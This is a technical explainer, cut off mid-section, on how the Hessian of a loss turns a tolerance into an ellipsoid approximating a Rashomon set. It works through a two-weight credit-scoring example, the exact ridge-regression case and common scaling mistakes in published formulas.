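# Describing the set of near-optimal models by an ellipsoid: what the Hessian of the loss reveals about a Rashomon set

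## What is a Rashomon set, and what does loss curvature measure?

A Rashomon set is the set of all models in a chosen class that fit the data almost as well as the best model in that class. It often contains many models, which can differ in the inputs they use and in what they predict for a particular person. When the models have numbers that can vary continuously, nobody can list the whole set, so researchers approximate it with a simple shape, commonly an ellipsoid (a stretched or flattened ball). The ellipsoid's proportions depend on how the model's error curves upward around the best fit. A table of numbers called the Hessian matrix describes this curvature.

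### A credit score with two weights

Suppose a lender wants to estimate the chance that an applicant will default on a loan. She has two features for each past applicant: x₁, the share of their credit limit in use, and x₂, their card debt relative to income. She rescales both so that the average applicant sits at 0 and a typical applicant about 1 away from it. Her model adds up θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ and turns the sum into a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−(θ₁x₁+θ₂x₂)). (A real score would also have a constant term.)

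The model is *parametric* because its parameters, the two weights θ = (θ₁, θ₂) that the lender chooses, determine every prediction. To compare different weights, she needs a *loss*, a penalty for each wrong or partly wrong prediction. A standard loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. If the model gave an 80% probability of default, the penalty is 0.22 if the applicant defaulted and 1.61 if the applicant repaid. Averaging over all past applicants gives the average loss L(θ), and the weights with the lowest average loss are the *minimiser*, θ̂.

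Say that θ̂ = (0.4, 0.3), with an average loss of 0.64. (Guessing 50% for everybody would give 0.69.) Now take the weights (0.7, 0), which ignore card debt altogether. Because heavy users of their credit limit also tend to have high card debt, the first feature can stand in for the second, and the loss might rise only to about 0.644. Few lenders would call the second model worse on that evidence. The Rashomon set contains every such model: all θ with

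L(θ) ≤ L(θ̂) + ε,

where the tolerance ε is the extra loss that a model may have and still count as near-optimal. With ε = 0.01, the weights (0.7, 0) are in. The size of ε is the analyst's choice; *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) describes it as typically matching a drop of 1–3% in accuracy.

### The name and the definition

*Rashomon* is a 1950 film by Akira Kurosawa in which four people give incompatible accounts of the same crime. In the essay *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) borrowed the title for the "Rashomon Effect", in which many different equations in one class have about the same minimum error. His simplest case was a regression in which an analyst wants the best five of 30 candidate variables. There are about 140,000 ways to pick five, and many of them generally come within 1% of the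 lowest error. He wrote out three equations to show what such a tie could look like, and only one variable appeared in more than one of them. He remarked that each "tells a different story about which variables are important." He had also seen the effect in neural networks when he trained a small one 100 times from different random starting weights and found 32 distinct minima with about equal test error.

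The set got its name and a formal definition later. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measured near-optimality against a reference model fixed in advance, such as a flowchart a hospital already uses to judge how badly a patient is injured. They also distinguished the population version of the set, which uses the expected loss over all cases the model could be applied to, from the empirical version, which uses the loss on the available sample. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, used the minimiser on the training data as the reference, which gives the inequality above. Other fields have different names for the same set, such as the ε-suboptimal set in optimisation.

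The inequality can define a set of parameters or a set of functions, and these need not match. A function is the rule that takes an applicant's features to a prediction. Suppose the lender had entered credit use twice by mistake, so that x₂ is a copy of x₁. Then the weights (0.7, 0), (0, 0.7) and (100, −99.3) all give identical predictions for everybody. The Rashomon set is therefore unbounded in parameter space, even though it contains only a small set of functions. Semenova and colleagues define their set over functions and move to parameters when that makes the computation easier. They also point out that the set can fall into several disconnected pieces around different local minima. An ellipsoid built from the Hessian is a set of parameters and is always a single piece.

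### When near-optimal models disagree about people

How much it matters that there are many good models depends partly on whether they treat the same person differently. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) defines *predictive multiplicity* as the case where models that perform about equally well overall give conflicting predictions for individual cases. It proposes two measures. *Ambiguity* is the share of people whose prediction at least one near-optimal model would reverse. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of predictions that could change by switching from the baseline model to a single competitor.

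Their paper gives a toy example with 100 points, 25 at each corner of a square, in which opposite corners have the same label. A linear classifier can get at most three corners right, and four classifiers do so, each wrong at a different corner. Any two of them disagree on 50 points, and there is no point on which all four agree, so the discrepancy is 50% and the ambiguity 100%, even though all four are equally accurate. In the criminal records that the news organisation ProPublica published about the COMPAS recidivism score, Marx and colleagues found a linear model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but reversed its prediction for over 17% of people. The choice of model affected the predictions for 44% of people.

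Different weights don't always have this result, though. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found 78 near-optimal scoring rules on data from Catalan prisons. The coefficients varied widely, but two rules drawn at random agreed on a random person 91% of the time. All 78 agreed on nearly 70% of people, and most disagreements were close to the decision threshold. The figure comparable to the 44% for COMPAS is the roughly 30% of people on whom the rules did not all agree, rather than the 9% disagreement between random pairs. The comparison is still loose, because Singh and Castillo's models also met fairness and monotonicity requirements, while Marx and colleagues searched the full set of linear classifiers for conflicts.

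The number of near-optimal models also doesn't reliably indicate how much they disagree. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 neural networks while varying one source of randomness at a time. Changing the starting weights often left fewer networks within the tolerance but more disagreement among them. Changing the order of the training examples tended to do the reverse. Curvature measures how far a model's parameters can move while its loss stays within the tolerance, so the effect on predictions has to be worked out separately.

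### Slope, curvature and the Hessian

We can picture the lender's average loss as a landscape in which the two weights are the map coordinates and the loss is the height of the ground. The minimiser θ̂ is the lowest point, and the Rashomon set is the area a lake would cover if it were ε deep at that point.

The *first derivative* of the loss is the steepness of the ground in a given direction, or the height gained per step. It is zero in every direction at the bottom of the valley, so it doesn't show how wide the lake will be. The width depends on the *second derivative*, which is how quickly the steepness changes as one walks. In directions where the second derivative is larger, the ground turns steep sooner and the lake is narrower. Close to the minimum, the height gained is about half the second derivative times the square of the distance walked.

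All this requires a smooth loss. The error rate jumps whenever a case crosses from one predicted class to the other and is flat between jumps, so its second derivative is useless. Analysts who want curvature use a smooth substitute, such as the logarithmic loss above. Marx and colleagues warn that models near-optimal on a substitute may differ a lot from those near-optimal on the error rate, so counting conflicts among the substitute's near-optimal models can give too high or too low a number.

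With two weights, one second derivative isn't enough. The ground may curve differently going east than going north, and a step east may also change the north–south slope. The *Hessian* H is the square matrix of all these second derivatives. For the lender, suppose it comes out at θ̂ as

| | change in the θ₁ slope | change in the θ₂ slope |
|---|---|---|
| per unit step in θ₁ | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| per unit step in θ₂ | 0.16 | 0.20 |

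The Hessian's two diagonal entries are the curvatures of the loss when only one weight changes. The two off-diagonal entries are equal, as they always are for a smooth function, and they are large here because the features overlap. If the lender has already raised one weight, the predictions are already too extreme, so raising the other weight increases the loss faster.

The compass directions depend on how the model was written down. In a long valley that runs diagonally across the map, the natural directions are along the valley floor and straight up its side. These are the *eigenvectors* of the Hessian. After a move from the lowest point along an eigenvector, the steepest way down leads straight back. After a move in any other direction, the ground also slopes to one side. Each eigenvector's *eigenvalue* is the curvature in that direction. For this matrix, moving along one eigenvector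 raises both weights equally, and its eigenvalue is 0.36. Moving along the other raises one weight and lowers the other by the same amount, and its eigenvalue is 0.04.

That is a ninefold difference in how much the loss rises. Moving from (0.4, 0.3) to (0.7, 0.6) adds about 0.032 to the loss, well over a tolerance of 0.01. Moving the same distance to (0.7, 0) adds about 0.004. Researchers call a direction of high curvature *stiff* and one of low curvature *soft* or *sloppy*. The lender could drop card debt from the score with almost no increase in loss because that change follows the soft direction.

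If every eigenvalue is positive, the Hessian is *positive definite* and the loss rises in every direction from the point, as in a bowl. If an eigenvalue is zero, the quadratic approximation is flat in some direction, as happens when x₂ is a copy of x₁. If an eigenvalue is negative, the loss falls both ways along some line through the point, so the point is not a minimum.

In a bowl with this quadratic form, the shoreline of the lake is an ellipse. With three or more weights, it is the surface of an ellipsoid, which in three dimensions looks like a rugby ball or a flattened pebble. The axes lie along the Hessian's eigenvectors and have half-lengths √(2ε/λᵢ), where λᵢ are the eigenvalues, so the lender's ellipse is three times as long as it is wide. The ellipsoid is finite only if the Hessian is positive definite, so *ElliCE* (2026), a method that uses such ellipsoids to advise people on how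 to overturn an automated decision, requires this.

### Good news for a designer, bad news for an estimator

An engineer or a lender usually deploys one model, but the rest of the set still matters. *Techniques for exploring the suboptimal set* (Skaf and Boyd, 2010) explains why for both design and estimation problems. In a design problem, the variables are things one may choose, and the loss measures how undesirable each choice is. A large set is useful here because the designer can pick, from many designs with nearly the minimum loss, one that also serves a second goal. In an estimation problem, the variables are unknown facts, and the loss measures how implausible each value is. A large set is then a problem, since values far from the best estimate explain the observations almost as well.

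The lender may be in both positions at once. If she only wants a score that works, the soft direction lets her choose the version that needs one less document from each applicant. But it also means she can hardly tell from her data whether card debt matters for default once she accounts for credit use.

Something similar happens with real credit data. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) fitted seven kinds of model to loan records from the American credit-scoring company FICO, with test accuracies of about 70% to 74%. They then scrambled one feature at a time to see how much each model relied on it. Scrambling the feature for the burden of revolving debt raised the loss of logistic regression by 23%, but made no difference to a two-layer additive model that was, if anything, slightly more accurate. Two analysts who each fitted only one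 of these models would have confidently reached quite different views of what drives default.

The set's size alone doesn't answer either kind of question. A round set and a long, thin one can have the same area, but only the thin one lets the lender trade one weight against the other over a wide range. She needs to know the set's shape because it shows the direction in which the set is long.

### Lists, samples and shapes

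Some model classes allow the more direct approach of listing every member of the set. A decision tree makes a prediction from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions about a case. If the questions come from a fixed list and the tree has a maximum depth, the number of possible trees is finite but enormous. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ for depth 4 and only 20 features.

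Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, produced the first complete list of such a set on real data. Their algorithm, TreeFARMS, builds trees piece by piece. If the finished branches of a partial tree already make too many errors for any completion to fall within the tolerance, the algorithm discards all its completions. The remaining set is often small enough to store. One published set for the COMPAS data has 1,365 trees, few enough for a person to browse. With a looser tolerance of 15% and a small penalty on tree size, the same data gave 10¹² trees, and Xin and colleagues turned to random sampling. A newer algorithm, PRAXIS, by Heile and colleagues, does not guarantee a complete list, but it recovers almost all of the set in their tests and runs orders of magnitude faster.

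The near-optimal models for the lender's score can't be listed like this, because between any two near-optimal pairs of weights there are infinitely many others. She could draw a sample instead, as *CASHomon Sets* (Ewald, Binder and colleagues, 2026) does for sets that span several model classes. Sampling requires very few assumptions, and it is often the only option, since efficient ways of constructing a Rashomon set exist for only a few kinds of model. But a sample can miss the far ends of the set, which she needs to know how large or small a weight could be. In many dimensions, blind sampling also draws mostly bad models.

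The ellipsoid is a more compact description. Once ε is fixed, it takes five numbers for a model with two weights (two for the centre and three for the Hessian) and 5,150 for a model with 100 weights. We can then answer questions about the most extreme member of the set with short matrix calculations.

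## How does the Hessian turn a loss tolerance into an ellipsoid?

We get the Hessian ellipsoid by replacing the loss with a quadratic function that matches it near θ̂. We can then write down exactly the set of points where the quadratic stays below a given level.

### From the loss to a quadratic inequality

Let δ = θ − θ̂ be the move away from the minimiser, and start with a model that has one parameter. A second-order Taylor expansion approximates a smooth function near a point from its value, slope and curvature there:

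L(θ̂ + δ) ≈ L(θ̂) + L′(θ̂)δ + ½L″(θ̂)δ².

The factor of ½ arises because the slope increases steadily with distance. If the slope of the loss is zero at θ̂ and the curvature is a constant λ, the slope at distance δ is λδ. The average slope over that distance is ½λδ, so the loss rises by ½λδ × δ = ½λδ².

With several parameters, the slope becomes the gradient ∇L, which lists the first derivatives, and the curvature becomes the Hessian:

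L(θ) ≈ L(θ̂) + ∇L(θ̂)ᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ.

The symbol ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so δᵀHδ is a single number. For two weights it equals H₁₁δ₁² + 2H₁₂δ₁δ₂ + H₂₂δ₂². The middle term comes from the overlap between the lender's features. It raises the loss if both weights move in the same direction and lowers it if they move in opposite directions.

The gradient term vanishes because, if the gradient at θ̂ were nonzero, a small step against it would reduce the loss and θ̂ would not be the minimiser. This argument can fail when θ̂ lies on the boundary of the feasible set, because the constraints may rule out that step. Skaf and Boyd therefore give the ellipsoid for unconstrained problems with a single minimiser and a positive definite Hessian.

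That leaves L(θ) ≈ L(θ̂) + ½δᵀHδ. Putting this into the definition of the Rashomon set, L(θ) ≤ L(θ̂) + ε, cancels L(θ̂) on both sides:

½(θ−θ̂)ᵀH(θ−θ̂) ≤ ε.

The Hessian ellipsoid comes from an expansion of the loss that ignores terms shrinking with the cube of the distance from the minimum or faster, so it is most accurate for small ε.

In *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023) followed these steps for models that add up one curve per feature, and used the resulting ellipsoid as a first guess for a better-fitting one. In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) followed them for image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with learned examples. They froze all of the network except its last layer, which is a multiclass logistic regression.

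### Why the half-lengths are √(2ε/λᵢ)

The off-diagonal entries of H couple the parameters in the inequality. To find the ellipsoid's axes, we switch to coordinates in which H is diagonal.

Because H is symmetric, it has a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to each other, and we can give each of them length 1. Put them side by side as the columns of a matrix Q, and put the eigenvalues on the diagonal of a matrix Λ. Then H = QΛQᵀ. Define new coordinates z = Qᵀδ, so that zᵢ is the distance moved along the i-th eigenvector. This change of coordinates only rotates the space (and perhaps reflects it), so it leaves all lengths as they were. In the new coordinates

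½δᵀHδ = ½(λ₁z₁² + λ₂z₂² + … + λ_d z_d²) ≤ ε,

where d is the number of parameters. Dividing by ε gives

z₁²/(2ε/λ₁) + z₂²/(2ε/λ₂) + … + z_d²/(2ε/λ_d) ≤ 1.

The standard equation of an ellipsoid has aᵢ² in the denominators, where aᵢ is the half-length of the i-th axis, so aᵢ = √(2ε/λᵢ). If one axis direction has 100 times the curvature of another, the ellipsoid extends a tenth as far along it.

The same reasoning gives the distance from the centre to the edge along directions other than the axes. If u is a vector of length 1, a move of length t along it raises the quadratic loss by ½t²uᵀHu, so the edge lies at t = √(2ε/uᵀHu). Here uᵀHu is the curvature along u, which is a weighted average of the eigenvalues.

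Donnelly and colleagues use this distance to draw models from the ellipsoid. They pick a random direction and a random number κ between 0 and 1, then move until the quadratic loss has risen by κε. By their formula, this covers a proportion √κ of the distance to the edge, although their text gives the proportion as κ. With κ = 0.25, the new model is halfway to the edge, and the quadratic loss has risen by a quarter of the tolerance.

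Measuring the ellipsoid along random directions is a poor way to find its length. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) compares this to measuring a needle or a pancake along random directions, most of which give a radius much nearer the smallest than the largest. The paper also shows that, for a model with d parameters, the variance of the curvature along a random direction is 2/(d+2) times the variance of the eigenvalues. Suppose a model has 100 parameters, with 99 eigenvalues equal to 1 and the last equal to 0.0001. The eigenvalues immediately show that one axis is 100 times as long as the others, but a typical random direction has a curvature of about 0.99, so it gives a radius within 1% of the short half-length.

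### A two-parameter example

Suppose the lender starts recording both features in units a fifth as large, so that a typical applicant is about 5 units from the average instead of 1. To keep every prediction the same, she divides both weights by 5. Each entry of the Hessian grows by a factor of 25, because it is a second derivative and each of the two differentiations contributes a 5. Her Hessian becomes

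H = [[5, 4], [4, 5]],

where the inner brackets are the rows. She also loosens her tolerance to ε = 0.02.

The eigenvalues of H solve (5 − λ)² − 4² = 0, so 5 − λ = ±4, and λ is 1 or 9. Multiplying H by (1, 1) gives (9, 9), which confirms that raising both weights equally has eigenvalue 9. Multiplying H by (1, −1) gives (1, −1), so raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount has eigenvalue 1.

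In the rotated coordinates z₁ = (δ₁ + δ₂)/√2 and z₂ = (δ₁ − δ₂)/√2, the ellipse is

½(9z₁² + z₂²) ≤ 0.02.

| Direction | Eigenvalue | Half-length | Weight changes at the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| both weights together | 9 | √(0.04/9) = 0.067 | ±(0.047, 0.047) |
| one weight against the other | 1 | √(0.04/1) = 0.200 | ±(0.141, −0.141) |

The area is π × 0.067 × 0.200, or about 0.042.

We can check two moves against the original inequality. Adding 0.1 to both weights gives ½(5 × 0.01 + 8 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.01) = 0.09, more than four times the tolerance. Adding 0.1 to one weight and subtracting 0.1 from the other makes the middle term negative and gives 0.01, which is within the tolerance. Changing only the first weight is an intermediate case. The curvature in that direction is 5, so the edge of the ellipsoid is √(0.04/5) ≈ 0.089 away.

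In the lender's old units, the same tolerance gives half-lengths of 0.333 and 1.000. Her models are the same, but the numbers that describe them are different. A half-length therefore means little without the units of the features.

### How the size grows with the tolerance

Every half-length is proportional to √ε, so changing the tolerance changes the ellipsoid's size but not its shape. Quadrupling the lender's tolerance to 0.08 doubles her half-lengths to 0.133 and 0.400.

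The square root also makes the set large relative to ε when ε is small. With a curvature of 1, a tolerance of 0.0001 allows a move of 0.014, which is 141 times the tolerance. Skaf and Boyd contrast this with a loss made of flat pieces that meet at a sharp point, as in a V, where the set grows in proportion to ε for small ε. When they cut the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 in two small examples, the set shrank by a factor of roughly √10, or 3.2, for the smooth loss and roughly 10 for the kinked loss.

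For the volume, imagine stretching a ball of radius 1 by a₁ along the first axis, a₂ along the second, and so on. Each stretch multiplies the volume by its own factor. The product of the eigenvalues is the determinant of H, so

volume = [π^(d/2) / Γ(d/2 + 1)] × (2ε)^(d/2) / √(det H).

The term in brackets is the volume of the unit ball. Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions; for even d, Γ(d/2 + 1) is (d/2)!. In the lender's example, d = 2 and det H = 25 − 16 = 9, so the formula gives 2π × 0.02/3 = 0.042, as before.

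The ellipsoid's volume grows as ε^(d/2), so doubling the tolerance doubles the area for two parameters and multiplies the volume by 1,024 for 20. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025) applies this rule to hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training a model, such as the size of each training step. If settings are sampled at random, the chance of landing within a given margin of the best loss is proportional to the ellipsoid's volume, and so to the margin raised to the power d/2. Here d counts only the directions with nonzero curvature, and the loss is assumed to be constant along the rest.

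The growth rate also determines how the models are spread over the range of permitted losses. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) study how fast a Rashomon set "fills up" as the loss limit rises, measuring volume instead of counting models when the parameters are continuous. In a Hessian ellipsoid, the share of the volume with an extra loss of at most s is (s/ε)^(d/2). With 20 parameters, only 1/1,024 of the volume has an extra loss of at most half the tolerance. If the lender's model had that many weights and she drew a model uniformly at random from her ellipsoid, its loss would almost certainly be close to the worst she was willing to accept.

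Volumes are hard to compare between models with different numbers of parameters. A ball of radius 1 has a volume of about 2.55 in 10 dimensions, 0.026 in 20 and 1.7 × 10⁻¹³ in 50. *Decision Aware Origin-Destination Demand Estimation with Structurally Constrained Data* (2026), which concerns estimates of how many trips people make between places, reports these figures and therefore enlarges the ellipsoid as the dimension rises. Zhong and colleagues correct for dimension by searching for a large ellipsoid with an objective that depends on the geometric mean of the half-lengths, which is a length whatever the number of parameters. Semenova and colleagues divide the volume of the Rashomon set by the volume of the whole model class and call the result the Rashomon ratio.

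### Ridge regression, where the ellipsoid is exact

For one common kind of model, the Taylor expansion leaves nothing out. *Ridge regression* predicts a number as a weighted sum of features. It chooses the weights by minimising the squared errors plus a penalty on large weights:

S(θ) = ‖Xθ − y‖² + μ‖θ‖².

X is the data matrix, with one row per case and one column per feature, y lists the true outcomes, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. The squared length of θ, written ‖θ‖², is the sum of the squared weights. S adds up the errors instead of averaging them, and ε here is the extra loss on the same scale. Semenova and colleagues prove that the Rashomon set for this loss is an ellipsoid.

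The proof is short. Let A = XᵀX + μI, where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying out the squares gives

S(θ) = θᵀAθ − 2θᵀXᵀy + yᵀy.

At the minimum the gradient 2Aθ̂ − 2Xᵀy is zero, so Xᵀy = Aθ̂. We use this to replace Xᵀy:

S(θ) = θᵀAθ − 2θᵀAθ̂ + yᵀy.

Setting θ = θ̂ gives S(θ̂) = −θ̂ᵀAθ̂ + yᵀy. Subtracting this from the line above, we get

S(θ) − S(θ̂) = θᵀAθ − 2θᵀAθ̂ + θ̂ᵀAθ̂ = (θ − θ̂)ᵀA(θ − θ̂).

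The Rashomon set is therefore exactly the set of θ where (θ−θ̂)ᵀ(XᵀX + μI)(θ−θ̂) ≤ ε. This holds for any tolerance ε, because the third and higher derivatives of a quadratic loss are zero, so the second-order expansion is exact.

The axes come from the *singular values* σᵢ of X, which measure how widely the data spread out along a set of perpendicular directions. The eigenvalues of XᵀX are σᵢ², so the half-lengths are √(ε/(σᵢ² + μ)), and the volume is

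[π^(d/2) ε^(d/2) / Γ(d/2 + 1)] × ∏ 1/√(σᵢ² + μ),

where ∏ means the product over all d directions. Wide spread in some direction makes the ellipsoid short there, since even a small change of weights along it alters many predictions.

The penalty mostly shortens the long axes. For 100 cases with two standardised features whose correlation is 0.9, the squared singular values are 190 and 10. With ε = 1 and no penalty, the half-lengths are 0.073 and 0.316. With μ = 10 they are 0.071 and 0.224, so the penalty shortens the long axis by 29% and the short one by less than 3%. If one feature were an exact copy of the other, one singular value would be zero and the unpenalised ellipsoid would have infinite length and volume. A positive μ caps every half-length at √(ε/μ). To get a finite volume without a penalty, Semenova and colleagues first replace the features with a smaller set of uncorrelated combinations.

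The ellipsoid's half-lengths and volume depend only on the features, the penalty and the tolerance. The outcomes y affect only its center, θ̂, so an analyst could work out the shape before collecting any outcomes. For the same features, penalty and ε, outcomes that are pure noise give a Rashomon set exactly as large as outcomes that the features predict perfectly. If she instead sets ε as a percentage of the lowest loss, a poor fit gives a larger tolerance and therefore a larger set.

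### The Hessian of logistic regression

The lender's model is a logistic regression, for which the ellipsoid is only an approximation. We can still derive its Hessian exactly.

Start with one applicant. Let s = θᵀx be the weighted sum of features, p = 1/(1 + e^−s) the predicted probability of default, and y the outcome, 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. Minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome simplifies to

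log(1 + e^s) − ys.

Its first derivative with respect to s is p − y, the gap between prediction and outcome. Because y is constant, the second derivative is the derivative of p, which is p(1−p).

To get from the score s to the weights, we use the chain rule. Raising the weight θⱼ by one unit raises s by xⱼ, so each differentiation with respect to a weight brings in one feature value. The applicant's second derivative for the weights j and k is p(1−p)xⱼxₖ. Averaging over n applicants gives the matrix XᵀWX/n, where W is a diagonal matrix that holds each applicant's p(1−p). If the lender also adds a penalty (μ/2)‖θ‖² to the average loss, its second derivatives add μ to each diagonal entry:

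H = XᵀWX/n + μI.

She evaluates the probabilities in W at θ̂. The outcomes don't appear directly here either, but they affect the probabilities through θ̂. This is one difference from ridge regression, where the curvature is the same everywhere.

The factor p(1−p) acts as a weight on each applicant's contribution:

| Predicted probability of default | p(1−p) |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 0.80 or 0.20 | 0.160 |
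| 0.90 or 0.10 | 0.090 |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 0.010 |

An applicant with a predicted probability of 0.5 adds about 25 times as much curvature to the loss as an applicant with the same features and a probability of 0.99. The logistic curve is almost flat near 0 and 1, so a small change in the score hardly changes the probability there. The gap p − y, which determines the slope of the loss, then stays nearly constant, so the applicant adds little curvature.

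This holds whether the confident prediction is right or wrong. If it is right, the loss is close to zero and nearly flat. If it is wrong, the loss is high and steep but nearly linear, so the applicant can strongly affect the position of θ̂ while adding almost nothing to H.

The diagonal entries were 0.20 in the lender's original units. With features of typical size 1, they could be at most about 0.25, so her model must be unsure about most applicants. A more confident model fitted to similar features would have a flatter loss and a larger ellipsoid. In the extreme case, some combination of features separates all the defaulters from everyone else. Without a penalty, larger weights then always improve the fit, so there is no minimiser and the curvature approaches zero as the weights grow. The term μI prevents this by keeping every eigenvalue at or above μ.

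### Factors that go wrong

Papers write the same loss in several ways, and mixing two of them gives an ellipsoid of the wrong size. The most damaging mistake is to combine the Hessian of the summed loss with a tolerance for the average loss. *ElliCE*, the method for advising people on automated decisions, defines its loss as an average, but the Hessian in its main text, XᵀWX + μI in this report's notation, lacks the factor 1/n. Its Algorithm 1 includes that factor, consistent with the definition of the loss.

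The largest data set in the *ElliCE* experiments has 9,470 rows. Someone who took the main text literally, and so left out the factor 1/n, would make the stiff half-lengths there √9,470, or about 97, times too short. The shape would also be wrong, because the missing factor affects the data term but not the penalty. Suppose the averaged data term has eigenvalues 0.2 and 0, and μ = 0.001, the penalty used in those experiments. The correct ellipsoid is about 14 times as long as it is wide, but leaving out 1/n raises that ratio to almost 1,400.

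Software can cause the same confusion. The *Linear Models* guide for scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, defines least squares as a plain sum of squared errors. It defines ridge regression by adding a penalty to that sum, as Semenova and colleagues do. The library's penalties for some other linear models use a different scale. In the developers' discussion *RFC New parameters for penalties in LogisticRegression*, a contributor notes that the parameter alpha has two meanings in scikit-learn, because only one version scales with the number of samples. With 1,000 cases, dividing the whole loss by the number of cases turns a ridge penalty of 1 into a penalty of 0.001.

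Mishandling the factor ½ causes smaller errors. *ElliCE* gives the general formula, which has the ½, within a few lines of the exact ridge result, which doesn't. Both are correct, because the Hessian of the ridge loss S is 2(XᵀX + μI), and the 2 cancels the ½. Using XᵀX + μI as H in the general formula would make every half-length √2 times too long. The scaling of the penalty also matters, because μ‖θ‖² adds 2μ to each eigenvalue of the Hessian, while (μ/2)‖θ‖² adds μ.

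For squared error, the following versions of the loss all give the same set of models if the tolerance is adjusted to match. Here ε is the tolerance for the average squared error.

| Loss | Hessian | Matching tolerance | Half-length |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, the sum | 2(XᵀX + μI) | nε | √(nε/(σᵢ² + μ)) |
| S/n, the average | 2(XᵀX + μI)/n | ε | √(nε/(σᵢ² + μ)) |
| S/(2n), half the average | (XᵀX + μI)/n | ε/2 | √(nε/(σᵢ² + μ)) |

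In one passage of their main text, Semenova and colleagues accidentally omit the penalty from the rise in the ridge loss. They write the rise as δᵀXᵀXδ, which is the rise in the squared errors alone. Their proof gives the full expression, which includes μ.

Skaf and Boyd give the ellipsoid's diameter as √(2ε/λ_min), where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue, but this is the longest half-length, measured from the centre to the edge. Elsewhere in the paper, they define a set's diameter as the greatest distance between any two of its points, which makes the ellipsoid's diameter 2√(2ε/λ_min). In the lender's example, the printed formula gives 0.2, but the diameter is 0.4.

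Finally, some papers, including one by Zhong and colleagues, state the tolerance as a ceiling on the loss itself. In their ellipsoid, ε corresponds to the ceiling minus the lowest loss. If the lender's lowest loss is 0.64 and her ceiling is 0.65, then ε is 0.01. Using 0.65 as ε would make her ellipse about eight times too long in every direction.

The lender can catch most of these mistakes by choosing a small ε, moving from θ̂ to the computed end of one axis, and recalculating the average loss on her data. The loss should rise by about ε. A rise of ε/2 suggests that she dropped the ½ from the inequality, and a rise of 2ε suggests that she left a factor of 2 out of the Hessian. A rise close to ε/n means that she combined a summed Hessian with a tolerance for the average loss.

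## Which changes to a model do the ellipsoid's axes allow?

The lender can move her two weights three times as far in opposite directions as in the same direction. Her data therefore determine the sum of the weights (the stiff direction) fairly well but leave their difference (the soft direction) uncertain.

### Why correlated features create soft directions

For a logistic regression without a penalty, the curvature along a direction u is the average over all applicants of p(1−p)(uᵀx)². Here uᵀx is how much an applicant's score changes when the weights move one unit along u. A direction is therefore soft if moving along it hardly changes any applicant's score, or changes it only for applicants whose predicted probability p is close to 0 or 1.

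Because the lender's two features are correlated, a typical heavy user of credit is about 5 units above average on both. Adding 0.1 to both weights raises this applicant's score by 1, while adding 0.1 to one weight and subtracting 0.1 from the other leaves the score unchanged. Most applicants are roughly as far above or below average on one feature as on the other, so the second change alters few predictions and increases the loss only slightly.

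If two features have equal spread and correlation r, the Hessian's eigenvalues are proportional to 1 + r and 1 − r. The lender's Hessian is 5 times the matrix [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]], so r, calculated with each applicant weighted by p(1−p), is 0.8. The eigenvalues are therefore 5 × 1.8 = 9 and 5 × 0.2 = 1. A negative correlation would make the sum soft and the difference stiff.

With more features, a table of pairwise correlations can miss a soft direction. If a third feature is almost exactly the sum of two unrelated ones, no pair has a correlation much above 0.7. But raising the first two weights and lowering the third by the same amount barely changes the predictions, so the Hessian has an eigenvalue close to zero.

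### The range of any weighted sum

The axes describe only a few special directions, but the lender usually wants to know about a particular quantity, such as one weight or one applicant's score. Any quantity of the form aᵀθ, where a is a fixed list of numbers, has an exact range over the ellipsoid. This quantity is the sum of the weights if a = (1, 1), the first weight if a = (1, 0), and an applicant's score if a holds that applicant's features.

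To find the range, we change coordinates so that the ellipsoid becomes a ball. Let H^½ = QΛ^½Qᵀ, where Λ^½ has the square roots of the eigenvalues on its diagonal. This matrix is symmetric, and multiplying it by itself gives H. Define v = H^½(θ − θ̂). Then

½(θ − θ̂)ᵀH(θ − θ̂) = ½vᵀv ≤ ε,

so v can be any vector of length at most √(2ε). Since θ − θ̂ = H^(−½)v, the quantity becomes

aᵀθ = aᵀθ̂ + bᵀv, where b = H^(−½)a.

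The product bᵀv is largest when v points in the same direction as b and has its full length, and it then equals √(2ε) times the length of b. The squared length of b is aᵀH^(−½)H^(−½)a = aᵀH⁻¹a. The smallest value comes from the opposite direction, so the range is

aᵀθ̂ ± √(2ε aᵀH⁻¹a).

Converting the best v back to weights gives the models at the two ends, θ̂ ± √(2ε) H⁻¹a / √(aᵀH⁻¹a). *ElliCE* sets a to an applicant's features and uses the lower end of this range to find the lowest score that any model in the ellipsoid gives the applicant. Skaf and Boyd compute the same kind of extreme for the true near-optimal set of a convex problem. They must solve a new optimisation problem for every a, while the ellipsoid needs only one matrix inverse for all of them.

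For the lender, H⁻¹ is [[5, −4], [−4, 5]]/9. Her best weights in the new units are (0.08, 0.06), and ε is 0.02.

| Quantity | Best model | Margin | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the weights | 0.14 | ±0.094 | 0.046 to 0.234 |
| First weight minus second | 0.02 | ±0.283 | −0.263 to 0.303 |
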